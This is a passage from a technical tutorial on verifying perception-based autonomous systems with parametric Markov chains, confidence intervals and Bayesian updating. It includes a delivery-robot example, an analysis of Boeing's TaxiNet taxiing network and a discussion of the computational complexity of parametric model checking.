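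A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of a low error rate. If the classifier misses none of 100 obstacle images, the upper bound on its miss rate is 3.62 percent at the 97.5 percent level, about the same as for 10 misses in 500. With the current false-alarm data, no result from fewer than 89 obstacle images can support the delivery robot's claim. To show that an error rate is below one in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 images without an error.

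### FACT, from counts to an interval

The delivery robot needs only two bounds and one substitution. For other Markov chains, a tool called FACT automates the calculation. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties*, set out the theory, and Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson (2016), in *FACT*, describe the tool. Păsăreanu and colleagues later applied it to their taxiing aircraft. For the delivery robot, it would work like this:

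1. The user supplies the parametric Markov chain and the query, and PRISM derives the formula *F*(*a*,*b*).
2. The user enters the counts for each unknown split, here 10 misses and 490 detections, and 100 false alarms and 1,900 correct reports of a clear path.
3. The user chooses a joint confidence level, say 95 percent. With *m* independent sets of counts, FACT gives each set the *m*th root of that level, so that the levels multiply to 95 percent. For two sets, each gets 97.47 percent.
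4. FACT computes an interval for every unknown probability. An optimiser then searches for the smallest and largest values of the formula inside those intervals, with the probabilities out of each state summing to 1.
5. These two values are the ends of the confidence interval for *F*.

With two-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals in step 4, the miss rate lies between 0.86 and 3.90 percent and the false-alarm rate between 3.97 and 6.20 percent. *F* then lies between 0.0013 and 0.0048. This whole interval is below 0.005, so the claim holds at this confidence level. If the limit fell inside the interval, the data would be insufficient to decide whether the claim holds. FACT uses a different interval formula, so its numbers would differ somewhat.

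The optimiser makes FACT more general than checking corners because it can find a worst point in the middle of a range, as for the robot at the fork between two aisles. It must find the true maximum, since stopping at a lower peak would make the interval too narrow.

The 2015 paper gives the example of a web server that must answer at least 2 percent of its requests from a particular cache. In the log, 3,174 of 5,884 requests were for static content, and the cache answered 187 of those. Multiplying the probability that a request is for static content by the probability that the cache answers such a request gives an estimate of 3.2 percent. The 95 percent interval is 1.95 to 4.61 percent, which includes the 2 percent limit. An optional search over other ways of dividing the confidence between the two probabilities narrows the interval to 2.08 to 4.49 percent after 85 rounds, and Calinescu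 and colleagues conclude that the server meets the requirement.

This example has two problems. First, the printed intervals for the two probabilities are more than twice as wide as those the paper's formula gives, and they match it only if the normal quantile *z* in front of the square root is squared. Second, with the correct formula, the interval for the product is 2.6 to 3.8 percent, and the server passes without any search.

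The search is the more serious problem, because the proof of the 95 percent guarantee applies only to levels fixed in advance. Trying many divisions on the observed counts and keeping the narrowest interval creates more chances to be wrong. The tool paper recommends switching the search on when the limit falls inside the interval, which is when users are most tempted to keep searching.

An analyst can get much of the benefit by choosing how to divide the allowed error before the test. According to Calinescu and colleagues, a lower confidence level, and so a narrower interval, can be justified for a parameter if the result is especially sensitive to it or there are few observations of it. Both conditions apply to the delivery robot's miss rate. Allocating 4.5 of the 5 percentage points of allowed error to misses and 0.5 to false alarms lowers the upper bound on *F* from 0.00455 to 0.00435.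 In the 2015 case studies, the search narrowed intervals by up to 14 percent.

Confirming that a system meets a requirement takes more data when the margin is smaller. In simulations of the web server, the success rate was less than half a percentage point above the required 99.5 percent, and FACT confirmed the requirement at 99 percent confidence only with 100,000 observations per state. For another requirement, with a margin of more than 4 points, 10,000 were enough. If the software had the same error as the worked example, these figures are too high.

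In another case study, engineers had to choose how often the nodes of a wireless sensor network should exchange schedules, subject to two limits on energy use. Based on an estimate from 1,000 observations without confidence intervals, any period between 6 and 20 seconds appeared acceptable. With FACT's 99 percent confidence intervals, only periods between 8 and 14 seconds met both limits.

### Starting from prior knowledge

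A confidence bound uses only the test counts. Engineers often have other relevant knowledge, for instance from an earlier version of the classifier, and Bayesian methods let them include it. They start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which error rates are plausible before the test, and update it with the counts.

A beta distribution is a convenient prior for an error rate because updating it gives another beta distribution. The prior Beta(1, 1) treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After ten misses and 490 detections, it becomes Beta(11, 491), which has a mean of 2.2 percent. To get a distribution for *F*, the analyst draws many pairs of rates from the two updated distributions and substitutes each pair into the formula.

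With this prior for both rates, the probability that *F* is at most 0.005 is about 99.5 percent after the larger obstacle test and about 80 percent after the smaller one. Assessors usually want a statement of this kind, which a confidence interval does not provide. However, the answer depends on the prior, which acts like imaginary data, and someone has to justify how much weight that data carries. For example, if the prior estimate is 1 percent and carries the weight of 300 imaginary images, 2 misses in 100 real images give an updated mean of (3 + 2)/400, or 1.25 percent.

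Zhao and colleagues, who analysed the underwater vehicle, ask engineers for ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose the prior estimate of the miss rate is between 1 and 3 percent, with a weight of 100 to 300 images. After 10 misses in 500 images, the updated mean lies between 1.6 and 2.4 percent, depending on the prior. If a test in fog instead finds 50 misses in 500, the range is 6.6 to 8.8 percent, almost three times as wide. The operator can take the wider range as a sign that the new data contradict the earlier beliefs. In simulations of the underwater vehicle, the software updated such ranges during the mission and substituted them into formulas derived beforehand.

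Catastrophic failures need another approach, because engineers normally redesign the vehicle after one, which makes the old data obsolete. The only usable record is therefore one without failures. Here the engineers state just one number, their confidence θ that a catastrophic failure from a given unsafe state is impossible. Many priors agree with that statement. Zhao and colleagues take the worst of them and show that after *n* departures from the unsafe state without a catastrophe, the mean failure probability is at most

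$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\cdot\frac{1}{n+1}\left(1-\frac{1}{n+1}\right)^{n} \approx \frac{0.37\,(1-\theta)}{\theta\,n}$$

With θ = 0.9, as in their example, this is about 0.04/*n*, some 73 times smaller than the confidence bound of 3/*n*. Part of the gap arises because the formula bounds a mean while 3/*n* bounds the rate itself, but much of it comes from θ. With θ = 0.5, the result would be nine times larger. The method is conservative about everything except θ, which the engineers supply, so an assessor should ask what their value is based on.

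At the 95 percent level, FACT's confidence intervals contain the true value in at least 95 percent of repeated tests, whatever that value is. The intervals that Zhao and colleagues computed for the vehicle instead show how much the updated mean varies across the priors that the engineers consider reasonable, and have no stated probability of containing the true value. The missions were simulated, so the true probabilities are known, and one of the seven intervals, from 0.0014 to 0.0032, excludes the true value of 0.001.

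*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to events that occur at some rate per hour. For rare events, engineers assign probabilities to a few ranges of possible rates, and the method finds the lowest and highest updated rates across all priors that match those probabilities. These two rates become the bounds of a transition-rate interval in the model.

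### Interval models

An interval Markov chain bounds each transition probability separately and needs no formula. The model checker computes the highest failure probability by choosing the worst permitted values in every state. This works for chains that are too large for a formula.

For the delivery robot, the answer is again 0.00455, because the miss rate and the false-alarm rate each govern only one state. The two methods can differ when one rate governs several states, as at the fork, where a shared error rate between 0.3 and 0.8 gave a failure probability of at most 0.5. In an interval chain, the second classifier's rate may depend on the first classifier's report, and the worst rate is 0.8 after a correct report and 0.3 after a wrong one. With 0.3 for the first classifier, the result is

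$$0.7\times 0.8 + 0.3\times 0.7 = 0.77$$

No single error rate produces this value, so the interval chain is safe but too pessimistic here. Allowing the rate to vary between situations is an advantage when the true rate does vary.

### Detection that changes with distance

A camera system usually detects a near obstacle more reliably than a distant one. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, build interval models for this case. Their example is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and has to brake in time. They construct the perception part in three steps:

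1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. They compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin. For 95 percent confidence overall, each of *B* bins gets an allowed error of 5 percent divided by *B*.
3. They widen each interval, because step 2 covers only the average detection probability in the bin. To estimate how much the probability changes inside a bin, they fit a smooth curve (a logistic regression) to all the data. They then add the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values to both sides of the interval.

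The width of the bins involves a trade-off. In one of the paper's simulations, the true detection probability is 18 percent at 50 metres, 50 percent at 35 metres and 95 percent at 5 metres. Suppose there are 100 test images for every metre. Around 35 metres, the interval then extends this far on each side of the estimate (at 95 percent for a single bin):

| Bin width | From limited data | From change within the bin | Total |
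|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 3 points | 24 points | 28 points |
| 2 m | 7 points | 5 points | 12 points |
| 0.5 m | 14 points | 1 point | 16 points |

Wide bins hold plenty of data but mix very different distances, while narrow ones have too few images.

The model must also divide the car's continuous distance and speed into a finite set of bins. From one bin, the car may move to any of several others. The model assigns no probabilities to these options, which makes it an interval Markov decision process, and the model checker considers all of them. The output is a range for the probability that the car stays safe.

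Cleaveland and colleagues prove that this range contains the true probability with the chosen confidence if two conditions hold. The model of the controller and the physics must include everything the real car can do, and the widening in step 3 must be at least as large as the true change within each bin. They do not prove the second condition, but they report that it largely held in their case studies and leave the theory to future work.

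A realistic test used CARLA, a driving simulator, with a version of the object detector YOLO11 and a parked red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. The detector produced 181,000 results over 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. Another 500 runs, with the braking system active, started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them. The 95 percent interval is 0.62 to 0.70 for the true crash probability, and therefore 0.30 to 0.38 for the probability that the car stays safe.

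The full method's range contained this interval at every bin width tested. Without step 3, the range contained it only when the bins were narrow. A model that treated the observed detection frequencies as exact did not do so at any width, so an analyst who used that model would have been wrong about the car's safety.

These results show that the ranges are valid in this simulator. They are weaker evidence that the ranges are useful, because a range can contain the true value and still be too wide to support a claim. Cleaveland and colleagues call their ranges quite conservative when the bins are wide. The bins' intervals also assume that all 181,000 results are independent. Each approach supplied about 360 images of the same parked car, so the data probably contain less information than 181,000 independent results would.

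### Choosing what to test next

When the data cannot settle a claim, more tests may help, but they should go to the rate that contributes most to the uncertainty in *F*. For each rate, multiply the slope of *F* by the standard error of the estimate:

$$\left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial p}\right| \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the delivery robot's misses, this is 0.106 × 0.0063, or about 0.00066. For false alarms, it is 0.013 × 0.0049, or about 0.000065. The miss rate contributes about ten times as much, because *F* is more sensitive to it and the test set has fewer obstacle images.

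Suppose the team can collect 500 more images and the observed rates stay the same. The upper bound on *F* falls from 0.00455 to 0.00393 if all the new images show obstacles, but only to 0.00453 if all of them are empty.

The same calculation can be used to plan a test. The uncertainty in *F* is smallest when the number of images for each rate is proportional to its slope times √(*p*(1 − *p*)). For this robot, that means about five obstacle images for every empty one. With the same error rates, 2,100 obstacle images and 400 empty ones would give an upper bound of 0.0038, compared with 0.00455 for the original 2,500 images. If an obstacle image costs four times as much as an empty one, the best ratio falls by half, to about 2.6 to 1. Planning a test this way requires rough estimates of the error rates, which a small pilot test can provide.

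More images reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance, and they do not help if they come from the wrong streets or season. The team should also decide beforehand how often it will check the claim. If it keeps adding images and recalculating until *F* falls below the limit, some unsafe classifiers will eventually pass by chance, and the 95 percent guarantee no longer holds. A team that plans five checks can keep the guarantee by allowing a 1 percent chance of error at each, divided between the two bounds.

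## A complete analysis: an aircraft taxiing by camera

TaxiNet, the Boeing network that helps keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway, is a more realistic example than the delivery robot. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the network's test results to build a Markov chain of the whole taxiing system and computed how often the aircraft would fail. They show the failure probabilities only as plots, but also published the counts and the code. The probabilities for two and three decisions in this section were newly calculated from those counts and that code.

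### The system and its two failures

A camera on the aircraft takes a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels. TaxiNet uses the image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line in degrees. A controller uses both estimates to steer, and then the camera takes the next image.

The analysis has two failure events. In the first, the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the centre line and has left the taxiway. In the second, its heading is off by more than 35 degrees, which would be difficult to recover from. Both are much worse than ordinary inaccuracy. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), which tested an early version of TaxiNet, Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line.

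The controller in the model works with classes, so Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted the network's numerical estimates into five positions and three headings:

| Position | Distance from centre line | Heading | Angle to centre line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 4.8 to 8 m to the left | Left | 11.7° to 35° to the left |
| Left | 1.6 to 4.8 m to the left | Straight | Within about 11.7° |
| Centre | Within 1.6 m | Right | 11.7° to 35° to the right |
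| Right | 1.6 to 4.8 m to the right | | |
| Far right | 4.8 to 8 m to the right | | |

This gives 15 combinations of position and heading, plus the failure states. The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight.

### What the test images showed

Boeing supplied 11,108 labelled images. The network's average error on them was about 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading. It chose the right position class for 62 percent of the images and the right heading class for 70 percent. The counts for position, with the true class on the left, are:

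| True position | Far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 101 | 145 | 152 | 0 | 0 | 398 |
| Left | 11 | 992 | 1,686 | 4 | 0 | 2,693 |
| Centre | 0 | 40 | 3,440 | 604 | 0 | 4,084 |
| Right | 0 | 4 | 1,119 | 2,173 | 8 | 3,304 |
| Far right | 0 | 0 | 151 | 254 | 224 | 629 |

The counts for heading are:

| True heading | Left | Straight | Right | Total |
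|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

When the aircraft is heading straight, TaxiNet reports "left" 30 percent of the time and "right" only 2 percent. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the position of the camera, which was on the right wing in the early version, may explain why the network does better on left headings.

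They also remark that the network makes no blatant errors, such as placing an aircraft on the wrong side of the centre line. It did so in only 8 images, but it reported "left" for 211 of the 1,972 images with a right heading, and these heading errors matter a great deal.

The model treats the position and heading reports as independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that counting pairs of position and heading would be more precise. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* later did this, with separate tables for bright and dark images.

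### How the aircraft moves in the model

The controller chooses one of three actions from the reported classes:

| Reported position | Reported heading left | Reported heading straight | Reported heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or far left | Turn right | Turn right | Straight on |
| Centre | Turn right | Straight on | Turn left |
| Right or far right | Straight on | Turn left | Turn left |

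The movement rules in the code use the true heading:

- If the aircraft is heading straight, a turn changes its heading to that side and moves it one position class to the same side. Going straight on changes nothing.
- If it is already heading to one side, going straight on moves it one more position class to that side. A turn the other way straightens it. A second turn to the same side is a heading failure.
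- If a movement would take it beyond the far left or far right class, it leaves the taxiway.

With perfect perception, an aircraft that starts in the centre stays there. The rules also bring it back to the centre from each of the other 14 combinations without a failure, so every failure in the model comes from a wrong report.

A decision takes five transitions, one each for the image check, the position report, the heading report, the controller and the movement. The code limits the number of decisions with a counter that starts at 1, and the aircraft can move only while the counter is below a constant *N*. An *N* of 3 therefore allows two movements, and an *N* of 4 allows three. A small *N* is reasonable because the system steers the aircraft only from one waypoint to the next.

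### A heading failure within two decisions

Starting from the centre, the aircraft needs at least two decisions to reach a heading failure. It has to turn to one side by mistake and then turn to the same side again.

The parameters *q* and *h* are TaxiNet's classification probabilities for position and heading. The first index is the true class and the second is the reported side. For example, *q*<sub>RC</sub> is the probability that TaxiNet reports "centre" when the aircraft is in the right class, and *h*<sub>SL</sub> is the probability that it reports "left" when the heading is straight. The controller treats "far left" as "left" and "far right" as "right", so each pair shares a second index.

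At the start, two kinds of report lead to a right turn. The network can report the correct position and a left heading, or it can report a left position and any heading except right:

$$q_{CC}\,h_{SL} + q_{CL}\,(h_{SL}+h_{SS}) = 0.8423\times 0.3041 + 0.0098\times 0.9790 \approx 0.266$$

The aircraft is now in the right class with a right heading. The same kinds of report make it turn right again:

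$$q_{RC}\,h_{RL} + q_{RL}\,(h_{RL}+h_{RS}) = 0.3387\times 0.1070 + 0.0012\times 0.4843 \approx 0.037$$

The product is 0.00978. Two left turns in a row are also possible, but they add only 0.000008. The first left turn has a probability of 0.12, but the second has a probability of only 0.00006, because TaxiNet rarely misreads a left heading. The complete failure-probability function for two decisions is

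$$\begin{aligned}F_2 ={}& \bigl[q_{CC}h_{SL}+q_{CL}(h_{SL}+h_{SS})\bigr]\bigl[q_{RC}h_{RL}+q_{RL}(h_{RL}+h_{RS})\bigr]\\ &+\bigl[q_{CC}h_{SR}+q_{CR}(h_{SR}+h_{SS})\bigr]\bigl[q_{LC}h_{LR}+q_{LR}(h_{LR}+h_{LS})\bigr]\end{aligned}$$

and its value is 0.0098, or about one failure in a hundred runs of two decisions.

*F*₂ is a polynomial rather than a ratio of polynomials because the counter removes all cycles from the chain. The expression in each pair of square brackets represents one decision and multiplies a position probability by a heading probability, so each decision raises the degree by at most two. The degree is four here and can reach six after three decisions.

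A third decision raises the probability of a heading failure to 1.7 percent. The aircraft can now also leave the taxiway, if it turns by mistake and then goes straight on twice. The probability that it leaves the taxiway within three decisions is 0.9 percent.

These figures are far too high for an aircraft in service, but the system was an early prototype. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that Boeing cared more about the trends than the exact probabilities and was using the confusion matrices to guide retraining of the network. They describe their analysis as average-case, not worst-case.

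### Which misreading matters most

One product, *q*<sub>CC</sub>*h*<sub>SL</sub>*q*<sub>RC</sub>*h*<sub>RL</sub>, makes up 95 percent of *F*₂. It corresponds to an aircraft that is centred and straight but turns right because TaxiNet classifies its heading as left. The aircraft is then on the right with a right heading, but TaxiNet classifies it as centred with a left heading, so the controller turns it right again.

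Three of these four factors are misreadings. The table compares them with a fourth misreading, in which the network reports that an aircraft is on the wrong side of the line. The slopes are based on the assumption that additional misreadings replace correct reports. The last column is the slope times the standard error of the rate.

| Misreading | Observed rate | Slope of *F*₂ | Proportional sensitivity | Uncertainty in *F*₂ |
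|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right heading reported as left | 10.7% | 0.090 | 0.99 | 0.063 points |
| Right position reported as centre | 33.9% | 0.028 | 0.98 | 0.023 points |
| Straight heading reported as left | 30.4% | 0.031 | 0.96 | 0.017 points |
| Right position reported as left | 0.12% | 0.129 | 0.02 | 0.008 points |

The last row has the steepest slope, but that misreading is so rare that doubling its rate would hardly change the result. The first three rows have almost the same proportional sensitivity, because each multiplies nearly all of *F*₂. Among those three, reporting a right heading as left has by far the steepest slope. It also contributes most to the uncertainty, because its rate is estimated from only 211 errors. To improve the estimate, Boeing should first collect more images with a right heading.

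An error can make a heading failure less likely. *F*₂ would fall slightly if TaxiNet more often reported a centred aircraft as being on the right. The controller goes straight on when the reported position is "right" and the reported heading is "left", but it turns right when they are "centre" and "left". Setting all error rates to their upper bounds therefore does not give the worst value of *F*₂, although this method works for the delivery robot.

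### Testing the zero entry

The zero in the heading table makes *h*<sub>LR</sub> zero in the model. Raising *h*<sub>LR</sub> to its 95 percent upper bound of 0.0014, and lowering the rate of correct reports by the same amount, increases *F*₂ about 1 percent, from 0.00979 to 0.00990.

The increase is small because the bound is tight. The slope for this entry is 0.076, almost as steep as the slope for right headings reported as left. If TaxiNet reported 10.7 percent of left headings as right, matching the rate of the opposite error, *F*₂ would be about 1.8 percent.

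The position table contains eight more zeros, and three of them could also raise *F*₂. Setting those three and *h*<sub>LR</sub> to their upper bounds increases *F*₂ by about 2.5 percent. So for two decisions, leaving out the transitions that never occurred in the test has little effect on *F*₂.

### Rejecting suspect images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a run-time guard, a check that rejects an image when the network is likely to misread it. If the guard rejects an image, the camera takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system hands over to a fail-safe mechanism, such as the pilot.

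The guard checks the values of neurons in three of the network's late layers against a set of rules. A tool called Prophecy found these rules by recording the neuron values for a separate set of 5,554 images and using decision trees to find combinations that occurred only when the estimate was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule has eight conditions and matched 755 of the images. The guard uses the rules that matched the most images.

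On the 11,108 test images, the guard accepted 9,125, or 82.1 percent. Accuracy on the accepted images was 66 percent for position and 76 percent for heading, only a few points higher than before. The failure probabilities fell much further:

| Failure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Heading, within two decisions | 0.98% | 0.42% |
| Heading, within three decisions | 1.72% | 0.75% |
| Leaving the taxiway, within three decisions | 0.91% | 0.39% |

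(One count in the published table for accepted images, 2,984, does not fit its row total. The calculation uses 2,894, which fits both the total and the printed probability.)

The guard more than halves the risk because it removes many of the most harmful errors. The guard rejected 135 of the 211 images in which TaxiNet misclassified a right heading as left, but only 9 of the 1,017 in which TaxiNet correctly classified a right heading.

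The model probably understates how often the guard would hand over control. It assumes that each new image has a 17.9 percent chance of rejection regardless of the previous one, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. But successive images of the same stretch of taxiway look alike. In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues had earlier used Prophecy to study TaxiNet on sequences of images, and one of their rules for heading errors matched up to 65 consecutive images. If a guard uses a rule like that, taking ten more pictures may not help.

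### Confidence intervals and running times

All the probabilities so far were calculated as if the observed rates were exact. For *F*₂ without the guard, combining the uncertainties of the individual rates gives a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points, and so an approximate 95 percent interval of 0.84 to 1.12 percent. This interval assumes that the test images are independent, but Kadron and colleagues explain that developers typically test such networks on images that a flight simulator generates at regular time intervals, so errors may come in runs. If the 211 misread right headings came in runs of ten, they would be equivalent to only about 21 independent errors and would contribute about three times as much to the uncertainty.

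Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT to compute intervals for three decisions at confidence levels from 95 to 99 percent. They plot them on scales marked up to 4 percent for leaving the taxiway and 6 percent for heading failures. The intervals are narrower with the guard than without it.

The comparison may exaggerate the guard's benefit, because the FACT code for the system without the guard swaps two counts. TaxiNet reported a centred aircraft as being on the right in 604 images and on the left in 40, but the code enters 604 for left and 40 for right. This makes mistaken turns to the right more common. The swap raises the estimated probability of a heading failure within three decisions from 1.7 to 2.5 percent, and that of leaving the taxiway from 0.9 to 1.4 percent. The code for the system with the guard enters these counts correctly. If the published intervals came from this code, those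 for the system without the guard are too high.

FACT also had trouble computing confidence intervals for the probability of handing over to the fail-safe mechanism. The intervals should widen as the confidence level rises, but some did not. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that FACT's optimiser could not handle probabilities as small as one in a million.

The larger obstacle was computing time. For the system with the guard and *N* = 30, which allows 29 movements, an ordinary PRISM check computed the probability of leaving the taxiway in less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop. FACT, which has to derive a formula and then search for its extreme values, did not get past *N* = 4, or three movements, within two hours.

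Even those intervals required a smaller model. The complete confusion matrices have 26 error rates. Păsăreanu and colleagues left out the nine transitions that never occurred in the test data, which left 17 parameters for the system without the guard. For heading failures within two decisions, FACT took 141 seconds with the unobserved transitions and 6 seconds without them, and the intervals were almost the same. The researchers could not get an interval for three decisions with those transitions included, so they could not check whether leaving them out still makes little difference there.

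## Why the formula becomes too large

PRISM checked 29 movements of the taxiing aircraft almost instantly when the error rates were given as numbers, but FACT, which needs the formula, could not get beyond three. An ordinary check stores one number for each state, while state elimination stores an expression on each transition, and these expressions grow with almost every state removed. Junges and colleagues warn that exact descriptions of the safe parameter values can be complex and hard to compute. The size of the formula depends on the number of parameters, the number of states, the time limit and the loops in the chain.

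### Four causes of growth

The number of parameters usually matters most. A polynomial of degree *D* in *k* parameters has at most

$$\binom{D+k}{k}$$

terms. The table gives this limit for two parameters (a miss rate and a false-alarm rate), six (a three-class confusion matrix) and 90 (a ten-class matrix):

| Parameters | Degree 10 | Degree 20 | Degree 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 231 | 5,151 |
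| 6 | 8,008 | 230,230 | 1.7 billion |
| 90 | 17 trillion | 4 × 10²¹ | 7 × 10⁵⁵ |

Many formulas have far fewer terms than the limit allows. The aircraft's formula for two decisions, *F*₂, has degree 4 and 14 symbols, so it could have up to 3,060 terms, but multiplying out its brackets gives only 18.

More states allow a higher degree. Hutschenreiter and colleagues point out that the degree is at most the number of states if every transition probability is linear in the parameters. For a chain with 1,000 states and one parameter, the numerator and denominator therefore each have at most 1,001 terms. The limit rises to about half a million with two parameters and to more than 10¹⁵ with six.

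A time limit can also raise the degree, because each extra step can multiply the terms by another error rate. Without a time limit, the delivery robot's formula has two terms in the numerator and three in the denominator. Its probability of failing within *n* steps is a polynomial of degree *n*. Multiplied out, this polynomial has up to 65 terms for 10 steps, 5,150 for 100, and 26 million for 7,200, which is an hour of driving. Most chains have no shortcut that avoids this expansion. The robot has one only because its chain shrinks to a single state that repeats.

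A loop can make a formula shorter, since one denominator covers any number of repetitions, but many overlapping loops make it longer. Suppose a chain has *n* states besides *fail* and *done*. From each of them it can move to any of the others, to *fail* or to *done*, and otherwise it stays where it is. If each move's probability has its own symbol, the denominator has 2(*n* + 2)ⁿ⁻¹ terms, which is 432 for four states, 65,536 for six and 1,062,882 for seven. If every step moved the chain forwards through the states, the denominator would be 1.

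### How the tool stores the formula

Suppose a robot passes 20 checkpoints, each with its own classifier. At checkpoint *i* the classifier is right with probability *x*ᵢ and makes a harmless error with probability *y*ᵢ. Any other error ends the trip in a failure. The probability of passing all the checkpoints is

$$(x_1+y_1)(x_2+y_2)\cdots(x_{20}+y_{20})$$

This product has 20 factors. Multiplied out, it has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, terms, because each term takes either the *x* or the *y* from every factor. If all the checkpoints used the same classifier, the product would be (*x* + *y*)²⁰, which expands to only 21 terms. The modeller can also replace each sum *x*ᵢ + *y*ᵢ with a single symbol for "no dangerous error", which leaves one term.

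Storm stores polynomials as products where it can, which keeps this example short, and caches earlier results to avoid recomputing them. But adding products can require multiplying them out. If the robot chooses at random between two routes with 20 different checkpoints each, its probability of arriving is the average of two products that share no factor. A tool that has to write this average as one polynomial must multiply out both products, which gives about two million terms.

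A tool can avoid multiplying out the formula by storing it as a list of the additions, multiplications and divisions that produce it. This list stays fairly short because eliminating *n* states takes on the order of *n*³ operations. However, the list makes it hard to detect that two long expressions are equal or that a factor cancels.

Cancelling matters once the chain has loops. If a tool adds 20 fractions with the denominator 1 − *q* and multiplies the denominators without looking for common factors, it gets (1 − *q*)²⁰ instead of 1 − *q*. Over many elimination steps, this growth can make the numerator and denominator exponentially large even when the simplified formula is short.

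The order of elimination affects the length of the intermediate expressions as well as the number of updates. Suppose a robot leaves its dock and enters a waiting state, which leads to ten crossings with separate miss rates. Each safe crossing leads back to the waiting state. If the tool removes the crossings first, the waiting state gets one loop whose probability is a sum over the ten crossings. If the tool removes the waiting state first, each crossing it then removes requires division by an expression that contains one more miss rate than the last.

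In one of the tests by Hutschenreiter and colleagues, plain Gaussian elimination with Storm's storage format solved the Israeli–Jalfon model with 31 equations in 253 seconds, while the faster of Storm's own solvers took 369 seconds. They believe the order of elimination explains most such differences. They also sorted the states into groups whose members can all reach one another and handled each group separately, which keeps the degree lower in most groups.

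### Few parameters and many parameters

For any fixed number of parameters, a computer can derive the failure-probability function in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. According to *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Winkler, Junges and colleagues, 2019), the number of terms is polynomial in the number of states and the degree of the transition probabilities, but exponential in the number of parameters. Once the degree is large, doubling it multiplies the maximum number of terms by about 4 with two parameters and by about 64 with six. A polynomial-time derivation can therefore still be impractical with six or more parameters.

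If the number of parameters can grow with the model, the function can be exponentially large even without loops. Hutschenreiter and colleagues prove this with a family of chains that have *k* parameters and *k* + 3 states. Every transition probability is linear, but the shortest sum that expresses the result has 2ᵏ terms. With 20 parameters and 23 states, that is more than a million terms. As with the checkpoints, each independent stage doubles the number of combinations.

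This result corrected a 2007 paper by Lanotte, Maggiolo-Schettini and Troina, which claimed that such a sum can always be computed in polynomial time. The claim does hold for a single parameter. The proof of exponential growth applies only to formulas written as sums of terms, so such a chain may still have a short formula in another form.

The calculation is much easier if the transition probabilities are known and only the costs are unknown. For example, an operator might know how often each kind of collision happens but not what each will cost. The expected cost is then a weighted sum of the costs, with at most one term per state. The weights are ordinary numbers that a computer can find in polynomial time.

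### Deciding whether any value breaks the claim

The analyst may not need the formula to support a safety claim. It is enough to show that the failure probability stays within the limit for all admissible error rates. This is a yes-or-no question, and its difficulty is separate from the length of the formula.

Without the formula, the analyst can give the original equations to a solver. The unknowns are then the error rates and the failure probability of each non-absorbing state, and the equations are nonlinear because they multiply rates by failure probabilities. A chain with 1,000 non-absorbing states and two rates has 1,002 unknowns, while substituting the formula leaves only the two rates. Having fewer unknowns is a large advantage because the running time of general methods for such problems grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

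Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, an extended version of the 2019 paper, determine how hard the question can become. They compare it with a general problem called the existential theory of the reals, or ETR. The input is a set of polynomial equations and inequalities, and the task is to decide whether any real numbers satisfy all of them. An example is whether there are numbers *x* and *y* with *x*² + *y*² = 1 and *xy* > 0.6. (There are none, because *xy* is at most 0.5.)

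A problem is ETR-complete if it and this general problem can each be translated into the other in polynomial time. A fast method for one would then give a fast method for the other. Salmani and Katoen describe ETR-hard problems as at least as hard as finding the roots of a polynomial in several variables. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for them, although a computer can always solve ETR problems with a polynomial amount of memory.

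The translation from polynomials to chains uses a trick by Ventsislav Chonev. Take the polynomial −2*x*²*y* + *y*, where *x* and *y* lie between 0 and 1. A chain cannot have a negative probability, but the polynomial can be rewritten as

$$-2x^2y+y \;=\; 2(1-x)xy + 2(1-x)y + 2(1-y) + y - 2$$

Moving the −2 to the left and dividing by 8 gives

$$\frac{-2x^2y+y+2}{8} \;=\; \tfrac{2}{8}(1-x)xy + \tfrac{2}{8}(1-x)y + \tfrac{2}{8}(1-y) + \tfrac{1}{8}y$$

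Each term on the right-hand side now corresponds to a path through a loop-free chain. The chain chooses the first path with probability 2/8, and then reaches the target if it makes three moves with probabilities 1 − *x*, *x* and *y*. The other three paths work the same way, and the remaining 1/8 leads to a dead end. The polynomial can therefore reach 0.5 exactly when the chain can reach its target with probability 5/16. This construction works for every polynomial, so questions about simple chains can be as hard as questions about polynomials.

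The completeness result applies when the question is whether some values make the probability at least, or at most, a given limit. A claim that the failure probability is *below* 0.005 fails if some rates make it 0.005 or more, so checking this claim is ETR-complete. A claim that it is *at most* 0.005 fails only if some rates make it greater than 0.005. Junges and colleagues prove only that checking this second claim is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method, and they leave its exact difficulty open. The results differ partly because an "at least" question may have a single solution with irrational values, while any solution to an "above" question has infinitely many others around it.

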